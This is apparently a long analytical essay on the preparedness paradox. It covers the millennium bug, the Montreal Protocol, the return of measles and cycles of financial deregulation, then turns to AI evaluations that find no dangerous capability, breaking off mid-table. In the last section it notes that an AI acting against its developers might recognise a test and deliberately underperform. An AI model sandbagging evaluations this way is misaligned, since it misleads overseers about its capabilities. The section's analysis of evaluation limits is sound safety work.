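Writers on the preparedness paradox often cite the millennium bug, ozone depletion and the return of measles. Few voters notice spending on flood defences, but most adults had heard of these three dangers and knew that people were working on them. The cases differ in what experts feared, what the remedy cost, how strong the evidence is that it worked, and what happened to public support later.

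### The date fault and the cost of repairing it

Early programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. In 1999 a program could subtract 98 from 99 and correctly calculate that a 1998 loan was one year old. In 2000 it would subtract 98 from 00 and get minus 98. Other programs would read 00 as 1900, and any program that handled future dates could fail before 2000. In *The Millennium Bug*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) recalls working in 1986 for a bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years. His boss warned that 180-day deposits would go wrong 180 days before the millennium, and ordinary current accounts at the millennium. The bank went ahead anyway and later paid heavily for repairs.

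Sceptics accept that faults like this existed but dispute how many there were, how much damage they would have done, and whether it was cheaper to repair them before or after they failed.

Forecasts varied widely, and some people expected civilisation to collapse. In July 1998 Anderson told colleagues that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut lasting more than two days, and a 20% chance of no measurable damage to the economy. Much of the fear concerned chips built into equipment such as lifts and air navigation systems. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, states that projections from late 1998 and early 1999 put the failure rate of these chips at 2% to 3%. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001%, so the earlier projections were at least 2,000 times too high.

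Nobody kept a complete account of the millennium bug repairs. The Senate Special Committee collected cost estimates for the United States and the world. Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament, gives the cost to central government, and Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* gives a figure for the whole country.

| Spending covered | Estimate |
|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion |
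| United States, public and private | $100 billion to $225 billion |
| World | $320 billion to $500 billion |
| British central government | £380 million |
| United Kingdom, public and private | £20 billion |

These totals probably overstate what the date fault cost, because organisations spent some of the money replacing old systems they would soon have replaced anyway. Many also found out for the first time what systems they had. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) describes a customs region that then scrapped almost 60 per cent of its local administrative systems without becoming less effective.

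### What went wrong in 2000

The Senate Special Committee knew of hundreds of failures, most of them minor and quickly corrected. One delayed by a day $50 million in payments from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. A ground station for a military intelligence satellite system failed, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. Some repairs caused new faults. A phone company's software update for the new year filled Milwaukee's directory of government numbers with errors.

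At least one millennium bug failure did serious harm. A hospital in Sheffield, England, had not protected its software, which produced 150 incorrect results in prenatal screening for Down's syndrome. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reported that the error went unnoticed for four months. The hospital wrongly classed four women as low-risk, and they gave birth to babies with the condition. Two others had abortions later in pregnancy than they otherwise might have.

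The true number of failures is unknown, since companies had no reason to advertise a problem they had already fixed. The committee noticed that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the international monitoring centre, although reliable news services had found many in those countries.

### Italy, small firms and the case for doing less

The economist John Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent preparing for the millennium bug was wasted. He compares places that prepared with places that didn't. Italy's official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999, and governments in Eastern Europe and poorer countries almost entirely ignored the bug. Taskforce 2000, a semi-official British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. In a Gallup poll on 28 December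 1999, 70% of Americans thought major problems were likely in other countries. Those problems did not occur, and schools and small firms that had done nothing to prepare reopened in January with few difficulties.

Quiggin adds that the evidence was available before the deadline. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their systems had to cope with the new dates early. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. The 1999 record could not rule out failures in equipment chips, which Gartner expected mainly at New Year itself, but it was still a reason to doubt the worst forecasts. Quiggin thinks organisations should have protected the few systems that could never be allowed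 to stop and repaired the others only if they broke, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

Anderson published his evidence three weeks before 1 January 2000, so it was not hindsight. He had earlier taken the bug seriously enough that it was one of his reasons for buying a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well in 1996. Cambridge University then checked the systems in its more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which treat patients, run particle accelerators and house thousands of students. Anderson concluded that none of the faults found so far would have seriously affected the university's work if everyone had ignored them until January. He had also noticed that British companies such as BT were each spending hundreds of millions of pounds while their counterparts in Korea and the Czech Republic used similar equipment and did nothing, so one group had to be wrong.

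### The engineers' replies

Tests before the deadline found many faults. Britain's Ministry of Defence identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical. The UK Government reported that 35 per cent needed fixing and 18 per cent needed major work. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the emergency telephone system broke down during a test on 29 December 1999. But not every fault that needed fixing would have done much harm, and staff had an incentive to exaggerate. One Cambridge department asked for a new microwave oven, and some asked to replace computer models on which others planned only to reset the date.

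Countries that did little also benefited from repairs that others had paid for. If an Italian company and an American one run the same program, its maker has to correct it only once. The Conversation answers people who call the bug a hoax by pointing out that software patches went out worldwide and protected users who had not prepared. BT told phone companies abroad what it had learned, and latecomers used diagnostic tools that Americans had developed. Even Anderson's university relied on manufacturers to deliver patches in time for its major equipment with date faults, including scanners.

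Quiggin answers that shared patches could not have protected Italy if, as officials had claimed, engineers needed to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia did not wait and copy the leaders, as Italy had. His first point is good for chips in equipment but weak for ordinary commercial software, where one patch works for every user. His second might justify any one country waiting, but not all of them, because somebody had to write the patches.

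Italy had probably done more than the comparison assumes. Computer Weekly reported that the £1.6 million critics often quoted as the Italian government's total spending covered only the running costs of national co-ordination. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) points out that large companies in Italy and Spain did not ignore the bug, whatever their governments did. It suggests that small firms coped because their systems were simpler and they could work around faults, for example by writing invoices by hand while somebody fixed the invoicing program.

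One direct comparison supports the view that the millennium bug repairs were needed. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, spent more than £1 million replacing faulty weather equipment in other countries. According to the UK Government, a number of countries that ignored the Met Office's advice had failures when the date changed. However, the government was defending its own programme, and weather equipment was a small part of what people had worried about.

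Repairs made after the date change also hid failures from the public. Joel Willemssen (2000), in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, testified for the US Congress's auditors that organisations used the New Year weekend to find and correct errors before they affected services. Some organisations abroad set their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem. Surveys before the deadline had found that more than 70 percent of companies had already experienced date failures, almost none of which the public had noticed. Quiggin reasonably counts all this in favour of fixing systems when they fail. Yet the weekend repairs went quickly partly because organisations had prepared for them with contingency plans and extra staff on duty.

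The evidence that the work was necessary is strongest for repairs to large, old central systems such as the one at Anderson's bank, which would have taken a long time to mend after a failure. It is weak for the campaigns that urged every small firm to act and for much of the hunt for faulty chips. Those who say the danger was exaggerated and those who say the repairs were necessary may therefore both be right about different parts of the programme.

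### How Americans changed their minds about the bug

At first, most Americans thought the millennium bug repairs had worked. A CBS News poll of 707 adults on 2 January 2000 found that 63% put the lack of problems down to the time and effort spent on repairs, while 32% thought the problems had not been serious to begin with. When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over in January 2024, 68% chose "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources", and only 14% chose a serious problem that had been effectively managed.

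The two polls are not strictly comparable. YouGov's answer options combined a judgment of the danger with a judgment of the response, people could say they were unsure, and some respondents were five years old in 1999. These differences could explain part of the fall from 63% to 14%, but probably not all of it.

The timing does not fit the preparedness paradox well. By 2 January 2000 people knew that almost nothing had gone wrong, yet most still credited the repairs, which had been in the news for months. Over the following 24 years, people may have forgotten the repairs and remembered the alarm. *20 Years Later, the Y2K bug seems like a joke* (Uenuma, 2019) describes how the bug became a punch line, and a joke about a panic is easier to pass on than an account of how programmers corrected old code. YouGov's results partly fit this explanation. Among people who said they had been concerned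 at the time, 25% thought the problem had been serious and well managed, compared with 9% of the rest.

CBS News also asked about terrorism, which officials had feared over the New Year weekend. Most respondents (59%) credited the government's precautions for the quiet weekend, while 32% thought the threat had never been serious. But the share who expected terrorism to increase in the new century fell from 69% in mid-December to 45%, even though one weekend was very weak evidence about the next hundred years. People can evidently give a precaution full credit and still become less worried about the future than they should be.

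Damage to later policy is harder to find. Governments closed their millennium bug programmes within months, but the work was finished. YouGov found that more Americans approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled the bug, even though most thought the effort wasteful. The Senate Special Committee reported that executives now gave more priority to protecting critical infrastructure, and it wanted Congress to take up that problem next. Commentators still compare newer warnings, including those about AI, to the bug, but its bad reputation does not show that later programmes lost funding.

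### Ozone and the world avoided

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. High in the atmosphere it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes sunburn and skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy some of it. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then reacts in two steps:

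Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the second step, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Nobody had predicted so large a loss there. The early models had left out the clouds that form in the extreme cold and speed up the chemistry. Forecasters greatly overestimated the failure rate of computer chips, but they underestimated the danger to the ozone layer.

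Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It initially required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments ended nearly all production, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an official estimate that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

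Researchers can't observe a world without the Montreal Protocol, so they simulate one, which they call the "world avoided". Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues published the best-known simulation in 2009. They assumed that production of ozone-destroying chemicals would have grown by 3% a year. In their model, the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that burns skin had more than doubled across the northern middle latitudes.

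The later figures show the chemical effects if nobody ever responded. They are not a realistic forecast, because governments would hardly have let production grow for another fifty years while the damage mounted. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues had to assume much less in a 2015 study, because they looked only at the years up to 2013. They estimated that without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by then.

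Measurements support the simulations. Chlorine levels high in the atmosphere have fallen since the 1990s, and Antarctic ozone has begun to recover. An international scientific assessment released in 2023 expected it to return to its 1980 level around 2066. Scientists have measured the chemical reactions, the chlorine and the ozone separately, so the evidence that the treaty worked is much stronger than any evidence that the millennium bug repairs did.

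In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh nevertheless suggested that the ozone hole and acid rain had never been worth worrying about, because people had stopped talking about them. This is an example of the preparedness paradox. The ozone hole still opens over Antarctica every spring, but it is slowly recovering because of the Montreal Protocol, and slow improvement makes little news. That explains the silence better than the idea that there was never any danger.

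Walsh's argument doesn't seem to have weakened the treaty. In September of the same year, the US Senate voted 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour, to ratify the Kigali Amendment, which extends the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, the climate-warming gases that replaced CFCs. Diplomats regularly hold up the protocol as a model, and Kofi Annan, then head of the United Nations, called it perhaps the most successful international agreement so far. Past success was one reason for the vote. Another was that American chemical companies wanted to sell the next generation of replacements, and a treaty is easier to extend when it has made influential companies money.

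### Measles after vaccination

No one had to forecast the harm from measles, because it was already happening. Before the first vaccine in 1963, measles infected 3 to 4 million Americans a year and killed 400 to 500 of them. Two doses of the current vaccine prevent about 97% of cases, and UNICEF buys measles vaccine for poorer countries at around a dollar a dose or less. The United States declared measles eliminated in 2000, after at least a year without continuous spread of the virus. Worldwide, the World Health Organization estimates that annual deaths fell from about 780,000 in 2000 to 95,000 in 2024.

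Many doctors explain what happened next as complacency. Vaccination makes a disease rare, parents who have never seen it come to fear the vaccine more than the disease, fewer children get vaccinated, and the disease returns. Even a small drop in vaccination can let measles return, because it spreads so easily that about 95% of people must be immune to stop it. Among American children starting school, coverage fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25. The share without full protection therefore rose by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.5%, and unvaccinated families often live near one another.

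The United States had more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most in over thirty years, and three people died. One outbreak in Texas had 762 cases, and an outbreak in South Carolina surpassed it in January 2026. Canada had more than 5,000 cases in 2025 and lost its elimination status that November.

Complacency doesn't explain the timing very well. Measles was already rare in the United States by the late 1990s, yet vaccination coverage stayed close to 95% for about two decades. If rarity alone made parents careless, coverage should have drifted down throughout that period. Instead, it fell after 2020, when the pandemic had interrupted routine appointments and made vaccination a partisan issue. Pew Research Center found that support for requiring the measles vaccine in public schools dropped from 82% of adults in 2019 to 70% in 2023. Among Republicans it dropped from 79% to 57%, while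 support among Democrats hardly changed, even though measles was equally rare for both. The share of adults who said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks stayed at 88%, so much of the lost support was for the requirement and not for the vaccine.

Distrust can also lower vaccination rates without a pandemic. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper on 12 children that suggested a link between the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Uptake in England fell from above 90% to about 80% by 2003–04, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Complacency about measles may have made the false claim more frightening to parents, because a rumoured side effect seems more important when the disease is rare.

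Other children miss the vaccine because they lack access to it. Between 1989 and 1991 the United States had about 55,000 measles cases and more than 120 deaths, many of them among unvaccinated preschool children in poor urban areas. Congress responded by paying for vaccines for children whose families could not afford them. Today many of the world's unvaccinated children live in countries at war or with weak health services, where children often miss the vaccine regardless of what their parents think of measles.

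Outbreaks can restore protection as well. After measles spread from Disneyland in the winter of 2014–15, California stopped letting parents refuse school vaccinations because of personal beliefs. The share of children starting school with all their required vaccines rose from about 90% to almost 96% in two years, although stricter checks by schools also contributed. A society can correct its complacency about measles after an outbreak, but it would have no such opportunity with a danger that was catastrophic the first time it appeared.

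### Why three famous cases cannot give a rate

After the millennium bug was fixed, people doubted that it had been a real threat, but they mostly still accept that ozone depletion was one. One plausible reason is that the bug had a deadline. Once it had passed, the repair teams went back to other work, and no institution had a continuing reason to explain what they had done. The Montreal Protocol still has a permanent staff and regular scientific assessments, and satellites photograph the ozone hole every year. Doctors still warn about measles, and outbreaks confirm their warnings. But three cases are far too few to test this explanation, which could have been made to fit almost any result.

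Disbelief in the risk did not clearly weaken protection in any of the three cases. People came to doubt the millennium bug after the repair work was over, countries strengthened the ozone treaty, and measles vaccination declined for several reasons.

Fame is also a poor basis for choosing cases. Writers pick the millennium bug and the Montreal Protocol because so many people mock the first and admire the second, so they are selecting cases by the memories they want to explain. This leaves out dangers that engineers removed with little public attention. To find out how often successful prevention leads to disbelief, researchers would have to list warnings when experts made them, before anyone knew which would become famous, and then track opinion and spending for each one over the next few decades.

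## Loosening financial rules after long calm

Banking is a better test than the millennium bug of the argument's last step, in which protections weaken. For three centuries, governments have tightened financial rules after crises and later loosened them. According to economists and lawyers, calm could lead to the next crisis either because banks and borrowers take more risk under the same rules or because governments relax the rules.

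### How calm changes borrowing

The economist Hyman Minsky is best known for the idea that financial stability leads to instability. In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), he sorted borrowers by how well their income covers their debts. A "hedge" borrower can pay the interest and repay the loan. A "speculative" borrower can pay only the interest, and needs a new loan when the old one falls due. A "Ponzi" borrower can't pay the interest without borrowing more or selling assets.

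In an invented example, interest rates are 6% and two companies each buy a $1 million building that earns $80,000 a year. The cautious company borrows $500,000 and repays it over ten years, at about $68,000 a year. The bold one borrows $900,000, pays $54,000 a year in interest and plans to replace the loan later. At 9%, the cautious company would pay about $78,000 a year, which it could still afford. The bold company would owe $81,000 in interest alone, more than the building earns, which would turn it from a speculative borrower into a Ponzi borrower.

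Minsky's theory is that long prosperity produces more companies like the bold one:

1. For years nearly everyone repays, so lenders and borrowers come to think they have been too cautious.
2. Banks lend more against the same income, and those that refuse lose business to those that agree.
3. Margins of safety shrink. A 10% fall in the building's price would cost the cautious company a fifth of the money it put in, and the bold company all of it.
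4. A modest shock, such as a rise in interest rates, leaves many borrowers unable to pay.
5. They sell what they own, prices fall, and borrowers who had been safe get into trouble too.

This can happen without a rule change, much as safety can drift in an organisation whose written procedures stay the same. The calm could also come from good luck, which would encourage borrowers as much as successful prevention would. But the theory does make a quiet record weaker evidence of safety. If people respond to calm by taking more risk, forty safe years show how the system performed with its old margins, which may no longer exist.

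### How calm weakens the case for rules

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the political version the "regulatory sine curve" because regulation rises and falls like a wave. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) starts from the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small, well-funded groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. Banks know what each rule costs them, while millions of investors each have little at stake and nobody to organise them. After a crash, public anger gives politicians a reason to organise investors, and a strict law passes. When the anger fades, regulators write the detailed rules half-heartedly and enforce them weakly, and eventually legislators cut back the law.

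Coffee's curve only requires voters to stop paying attention, even if nobody concludes that the risk was small. Aizenman's model in *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under and Overregulation* is closer to the preparedness paradox. People in the model are unsure how likely a crisis is and use Bayes' rule to lower their estimate as quiet years pass, so the majority supports less regulation. In *Regulatory Cycles*, Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022) get a similar cycle from elections in which competent politicians take risks with regulation to show voters their competence. Since different causes can produce the same cycle, finding one in history doesn't show that calm changed anyone's mind about the danger.

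Jihad Dagher, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, has made the fullest search for such a cycle. In *Regulatory Cycles* (2018), he examined ten famous booms and crashes, relying on other scholars' histories of each.

| Crisis | What governments did during the boom | What they did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| England, 1720 | Let the South Sea Company set its own terms for taking over public debt | Restricted share trading and enforced limits on new companies |
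| England, 1825 | Repealed those limits on companies | Allowed larger banks with more shareholders |
| United States, 1929 | Let banks make longer property loans and tolerated their share-dealing affiliates | Insured deposits and separated ordinary from investment banking |
| Japan, early 1990s | Freed capital markets and cut supervisory staff | Created a new financial regulator |
| Sweden, early 1990s | Lifted old banking controls without weakening supervision | Made the central bank independent |
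| South Korea, 1997 | Lifted old controls while oversight of well-connected borrowers weakened | Created a new supervisory agency |
| United States, 2000 (technology shares) | Loosened securities rules | Passed stricter rules on company accounts |
| Ireland, 2008 | Let banks decide how to meet broad principles | Gave the central bank a more intrusive role |
| United States, 2007–09 | Exempted most privately traded derivatives from oversight | Passed the Dodd-Frank Act |
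| Spain, 2008 | Left savings banks and land use to regional politicians | Moved the savings banks' business to new commercial banks |

Dagher concludes that governments usually encouraged the boom by subsidising credit or relaxing supervision, then tightened the rules after the crash. In most cases, voters then removed the party in power. He considers Sweden the weakest fit for this pattern, possibly because it had little corruption and strong institutions.

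The pattern is striking, but Dagher took his cases mainly from a well-known list of great bubbles, so he can't say how often governments loosened rules without a crisis following, or left them alone through a long calm. Loosening is also hard to measure. For example, Ireland's central bank spent more on staff during the country's boom, even though the government openly favoured light regulation.

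These politicians also had reasons unrelated to calm. In 1720 the South Sea Company bribed members of Parliament. In 1825 some members who opposed stricter enforcement had money in the new companies. Parliament repealed the old limits that June, and by the end of 1826 nearly 10% of English banks had failed. Parliament also sometimes loosened rules after a crash. After 1825, it let banks have more partners because it thought small banks were too weak to survive a panic.

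### From the bank failures of the 1930s to 1999

About 9,000 of the 23,000 US banks failed during the Great Depression, according to *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle* (2025), a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. Congress responded with federal deposit insurance, which gave ordinary savers less reason to rush to withdraw their money. The Banking Act of 1933 also capped the interest banks could pay on deposits, to discourage them from chasing risky profits. The best-known part of that law, usually called Glass-Steagall, separated banks that took deposits from firms that issued and traded securities such as shares and bonds.

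A long period with few bank failures followed. Dagher notes that the United States had no financial crisis until the mid-1980s despite decades of rapid growth, which suggests the laws helped. But Congress had introduced several protections at about the same time, so we can't tell from the calm how much the separation of banks contributed. Deposit insurance alone might explain much of it.

Coffee (2018) writes in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* that the laws also stood largely untouched until the 1980s. They survived the calm of the 1950s and 1960s, which suggests that calm alone does not make people abandon a protection.

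The first big loosening came when part of the industry was already in trouble. Savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, had made long-term loans at fixed rates using deposits that savers could soon withdraw. When inflation and interest rates rose, the associations had to pay savers more while their old mortgages earned the same. They were also losing savers to money market funds, which were not subject to the caps on deposit interest rates. Congress removed the caps and let the associations make other kinds of loans. Congress and the associations' regulator also weakened the rules on capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to.

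Barr explains that lawmakers hoped the associations would outgrow their problems. Many made riskier loans instead, and cleaning up the industry cost $160 billion. Calm was not the reason for this loosening. The caps were out of date, but removing them without adding other safeguards increased the eventual losses.

By 1999 the Federal Reserve had spent more than a decade letting banks do more securities business. Congress then repealed the main rules separating banking from the securities business, with large majorities and the support of Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers. Dagher attributes the pressure for repeal to recent good experience with banks' wider activities, technology that made it easier to combine financial businesses, and lobbying.

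Calm was therefore one of the reasons. Regulators had partly lifted the rule and seen no disaster, which was better evidence about what happens without it than calm under the full rule would have been. But most of that experience came from a period of strong growth, so it could not show how the combined firms would cope with a crash. Senator Byron Dorgan, who opposed the repeal, predicted that in ten years people would say they had done it "because we forgot the lessons of the past".

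### Did the 1999 repeal contribute to the crisis of 2008?

Falling house prices and bad mortgages set off the worst financial crisis since the 1930s shortly before Dorgan's ten years were up. The old law separating investment banks from deposit-taking banks would not have stopped Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers from doing what ruined them, because they were investment banks that had not merged with large deposit-taking banks. That law also let banks make bad mortgage loans. Both facts weaken the case for blaming the repeal, even though the crisis followed it. Cato Institute's *Handicapping financial reform* instead blames weak regulation, especially of capital, and government subsidies for risky housing finance.

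Barr's criticism of the 1999 law is more convincing than the claim that the repeal alone caused the crisis. He objects that Congress let financial companies expand without rules to match their new risks, and left investment banks and insurance groups outside the new framework while they competed with banks. On this view, the lack of adequate new rules did more harm than ending the separation.

Other deregulation has a clearer connection to the 2008 crisis. In the late 1990s Brooksley Born, who headed the agency that regulated futures trading, warned about derivatives traded privately between firms, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin replied that her agency's oversight would create uncertainty over trillions of dollars of transactions. Congress exempted most of the market from that oversight in 2000.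 Greenspan had opposed regulating these derivatives, but after the crisis he came to see the exemption as one of the causes.

Born's opponents worried about disrupting a profitable market. In Dagher's account, they did not rely on a long accident-free record, and the market was too new to have one.

### Dodd-Frank and Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 strengthened bank capital and required stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. It also applied closer supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Coffee dates the start of the retreat from these rules to 2012, about two years after the act passed, when the economy was still recovering. He also complains that regulators never adopted the planned limits on bankers' bonuses. The laws of the 1930s, by contrast, had survived forty years of calm.

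Coffee thinks one cause was that the public never clearly understood who was to blame for 2008. Bankers could also argue that lighter rules would mean more jobs and easier credit, which almost everyone wants. Public opinion may have helped them. Dagher cites polls by YouGov and others in which more people favoured financial regulation in 2012, but support fell as the economy recovered. These polls are the closest the American record comes to evidence that calm reduced support, although they don't show whether people had come to think another crisis unlikely.

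In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. While the bill was before Congress, Dagher described it in ProMarket as relief for small and mid-sized banks. President Trump had earlier promised to replace Dodd-Frank with policies that would "encourage economic growth and job creation". The stated case was therefore about cost and growth, not the years without a crisis. Coffee, a critic of deregulation, thought $50 billion had probably been too low and $250 billion might be too high.

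Silicon Valley Bank, with a little over $200 billion in assets, was below the new threshold when it failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Customers then rushed to withdraw their deposits, most of which were too large for insurance to cover. The same mismatch between long-term assets and short-term deposits had hurt savings and loan associations forty years earlier.

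The Federal Reserve's own review, which Barr led, blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had been slow to recognise the problems and to make the bank fix them, and that looser rules and a less assertive approach after 2018 had weakened supervision. Appel (2026) goes further in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, arguing that the Fed board's decisions made the failure possible.

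Michelle Bowman, who now has Barr's former job as vice chair for supervision, had wanted an independent review since 2023. The review's first findings came out in September 2026. *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026) reports her view that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before the collapse. If she is right, supervisors might have acted without any change in the law. But *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) points out that these first findings reassess three earlier government reviews, so they are more a new interpretation than new evidence.

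Both explanations could be true, because looser rules can also make supervisors more hesitant. Even a visible disaster doesn't necessarily restore support for a protection, since people who disagreed about the rules before the bank failed could each find backing for their views in how it failed.

### The easing of 2025 and 2026

Regulators began another round of loosening in 2025, two years after Silicon Valley Bank failed. They first relaxed a rule that makes the largest banks hold capital against all their assets, including very safe ones such as US government bonds. They wanted to make it easier for banks to hold and trade these bonds. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*, reports Bowman's claim that banks are using the extra room to hold more of those bonds.

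On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve completed changes to its stress tests, which it said would make the tests more open and the resulting capital requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). The board voted 6–1 for the package, which averages each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

A larger change is to the last part of the Basel rules, the international capital standards that governments agreed after 2008. An earlier American version might have raised capital requirements by 20%, whereas the version proposed in March 2026 would lower them by about 5% (CFi.CN, *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利*, 2026). Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the final rule would give banks certainty for long-term planning, and she expects the Federal Reserve to vote on it by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

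None of these reasons is that banks have been safe for a long time, which would have been hard to argue so soon after 2023. A change of government seems a better explanation. Brookings Institution's *Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr* (2025) notes that officials appointed by President Trump are changing rules written after 2008 and during the Biden years. Mendez (2026), in *New capital proposals set the banking industry on a dangerous course*, sees echoes of past credit crises in the plans. Nobody can yet tell whether that warning is right, and a few years without a crisis would not settle the question.

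### Lobbying, competition and outdated rules

Barr thinks memory explains much of the loosening. As a crisis recedes, he argues, people think a repeat less likely and start to see the rules as a burden. These are almost exactly the second and third steps of the argument about AI. But Barr gives no measurements of what people believed, and he ran supervision from 2022 to early 2025, so he is partly defending his own work. He also counts regulators' mere failure to keep up with new kinds of finance as "weakening". By that definition, almost any crisis will follow a weakening, because a crisis usually exposes something the rules had missed.

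Lobbying explains more of the details, such as why rules on bonuses disappeared while the public was still angry about bailouts. A comparison with Europe supports this explanation. Coffee had seen no similar retreat there by 2018, and he suggests that lobbyists find it harder to win over the European Union, where no single party or leader can change the law. If he is right, political institutions affect whether rules survive a quiet period. The comparison is imperfect, however, because several European countries had a further debt crisis after 2010 and so had more recent reasons to be careful. Lobbying is also fairly constant, so something else, plausibly public inattention during calm periods, must explain why it succeeds at some times and fails at others.

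There is less support in this record for foreign competition as a reason for loosening rules. Its clearest role was in 2004, when the largest American investment banks sought a voluntary scheme of supervision at home that also let them borrow more. Even then, they were trying to avoid stricter treatment by the European Union, rather than responding to business lost to foreign rivals.

Some financial rules were worth removing. For decades, American banks could not open branches in other states, which left many small banks dependent on one local economy. Dagher reports a consensus among economists that lifting this restriction in 1994 was good because it let banks spread their risks. Romano, in *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, argues that Dodd-Frank was costly to carry out because of its political origins. If legislators write laws in a hurry after a crash, some later loosening will correct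 their mistakes, and treating every loosening as forgetfulness will overstate how much societies forget.

In the United States, long calm seems to have made it easier to loosen financial rules, rather than being the reason for loosening them. A good record was clearly part of the argument only in 1999, and that record came partly from earlier relaxation of the rule.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

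AI developers resemble Coffee's banks in some respects. They are few, rich and well informed about what each rule would cost them, while the people the rules protect are numerous and scattered. The rules are technical, so voters may not notice when they change. AI also changes quickly, so some rules really will become outdated, and developers can plausibly claim that others have too. Minsky's private version may also apply, since a company whose AI system has worked without trouble for a year may give it more authority and check it less often, even if no law or safety policy has changed.

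But people who argue about bank rules have much more evidence than people who argue about AI rules. Barr notes that in the Depression, states with stricter rules, such as higher capital requirements, had lower rates of bank failure. AI policy mostly lacks such comparisons between protected and unprotected places. Regulators can also use a bank's capital to estimate roughly how large a loss the bank could survive, but nobody has an equivalent number for how much misuse an AI safeguard could withstand.

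AI also has no long record of calm or crisis. American bank rules survived four quiet decades partly because a generation remembered the Depression, but no AI catastrophe has left people with a similar memory. Coffee's curve begins with a crash that briefly makes strict laws possible, so it is little guide to rules that governments adopt before any crash. Those rules might be weaker from the start, or they might last longer because nobody wrote them in anger.

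## AI evaluations that find no dangerous capability

When testers find nothing dangerous in an AI model, people may reasonably ask why it needs safeguards. But that result applies only to the model tested, the tasks used and the level of effort made to draw out the model's abilities. People who repeat the result later can easily leave out these limits.

### What a null result can rule out

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they argue that an evaluation can establish only the minimum a model can do. A model that fails a task might succeed with better instructions, extra software or more training, and testers have no reliable way of knowing when they have found everything it can do.

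For example, in one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting tools, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

To assess misuse, however, testers only need to know what attackers could get out of the model, not the absolute upper limit of its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a null result could be reassuring if the testers were better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities, for example because they had a version without safety training, but they think current evaluations still miss too much. It is easier for testers to outdo amateurs than a government weapons programme. Outdoing attackers is hardest with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because attackers have the same access as the testers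 and can keep trying new techniques for years.

Developers also test for simpler "precursor" abilities that should appear before dangerous ones. If they find none, they assume that a somewhat stronger model will be safe. Barnett and Thiergart object that the precursor and dangerous abilities might appear together, or too close together for a test to find the precursor first. Barnett and Thiergart trust null results even less for an AI that might act against its developers, since it could recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

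A null result is still evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the test was to find the ability. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a model has a dangerous ability, and the test for it never gives false positives. A null result should lower that confidence to about 9% if the test had a 90% chance of finding the ability if the model has it, but only to about 44% if that chance was 20%.

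### Testing with and without safeguards

Testers can turn a model's safeguards off to measure its capability, or leave them on to measure how well the safeguards work. A low score with the safeguards on is ambiguous because the model may lack the capability or the safeguards may have blocked its use.

| Score without safeguards | Score with safeguards | Most likely explanation |
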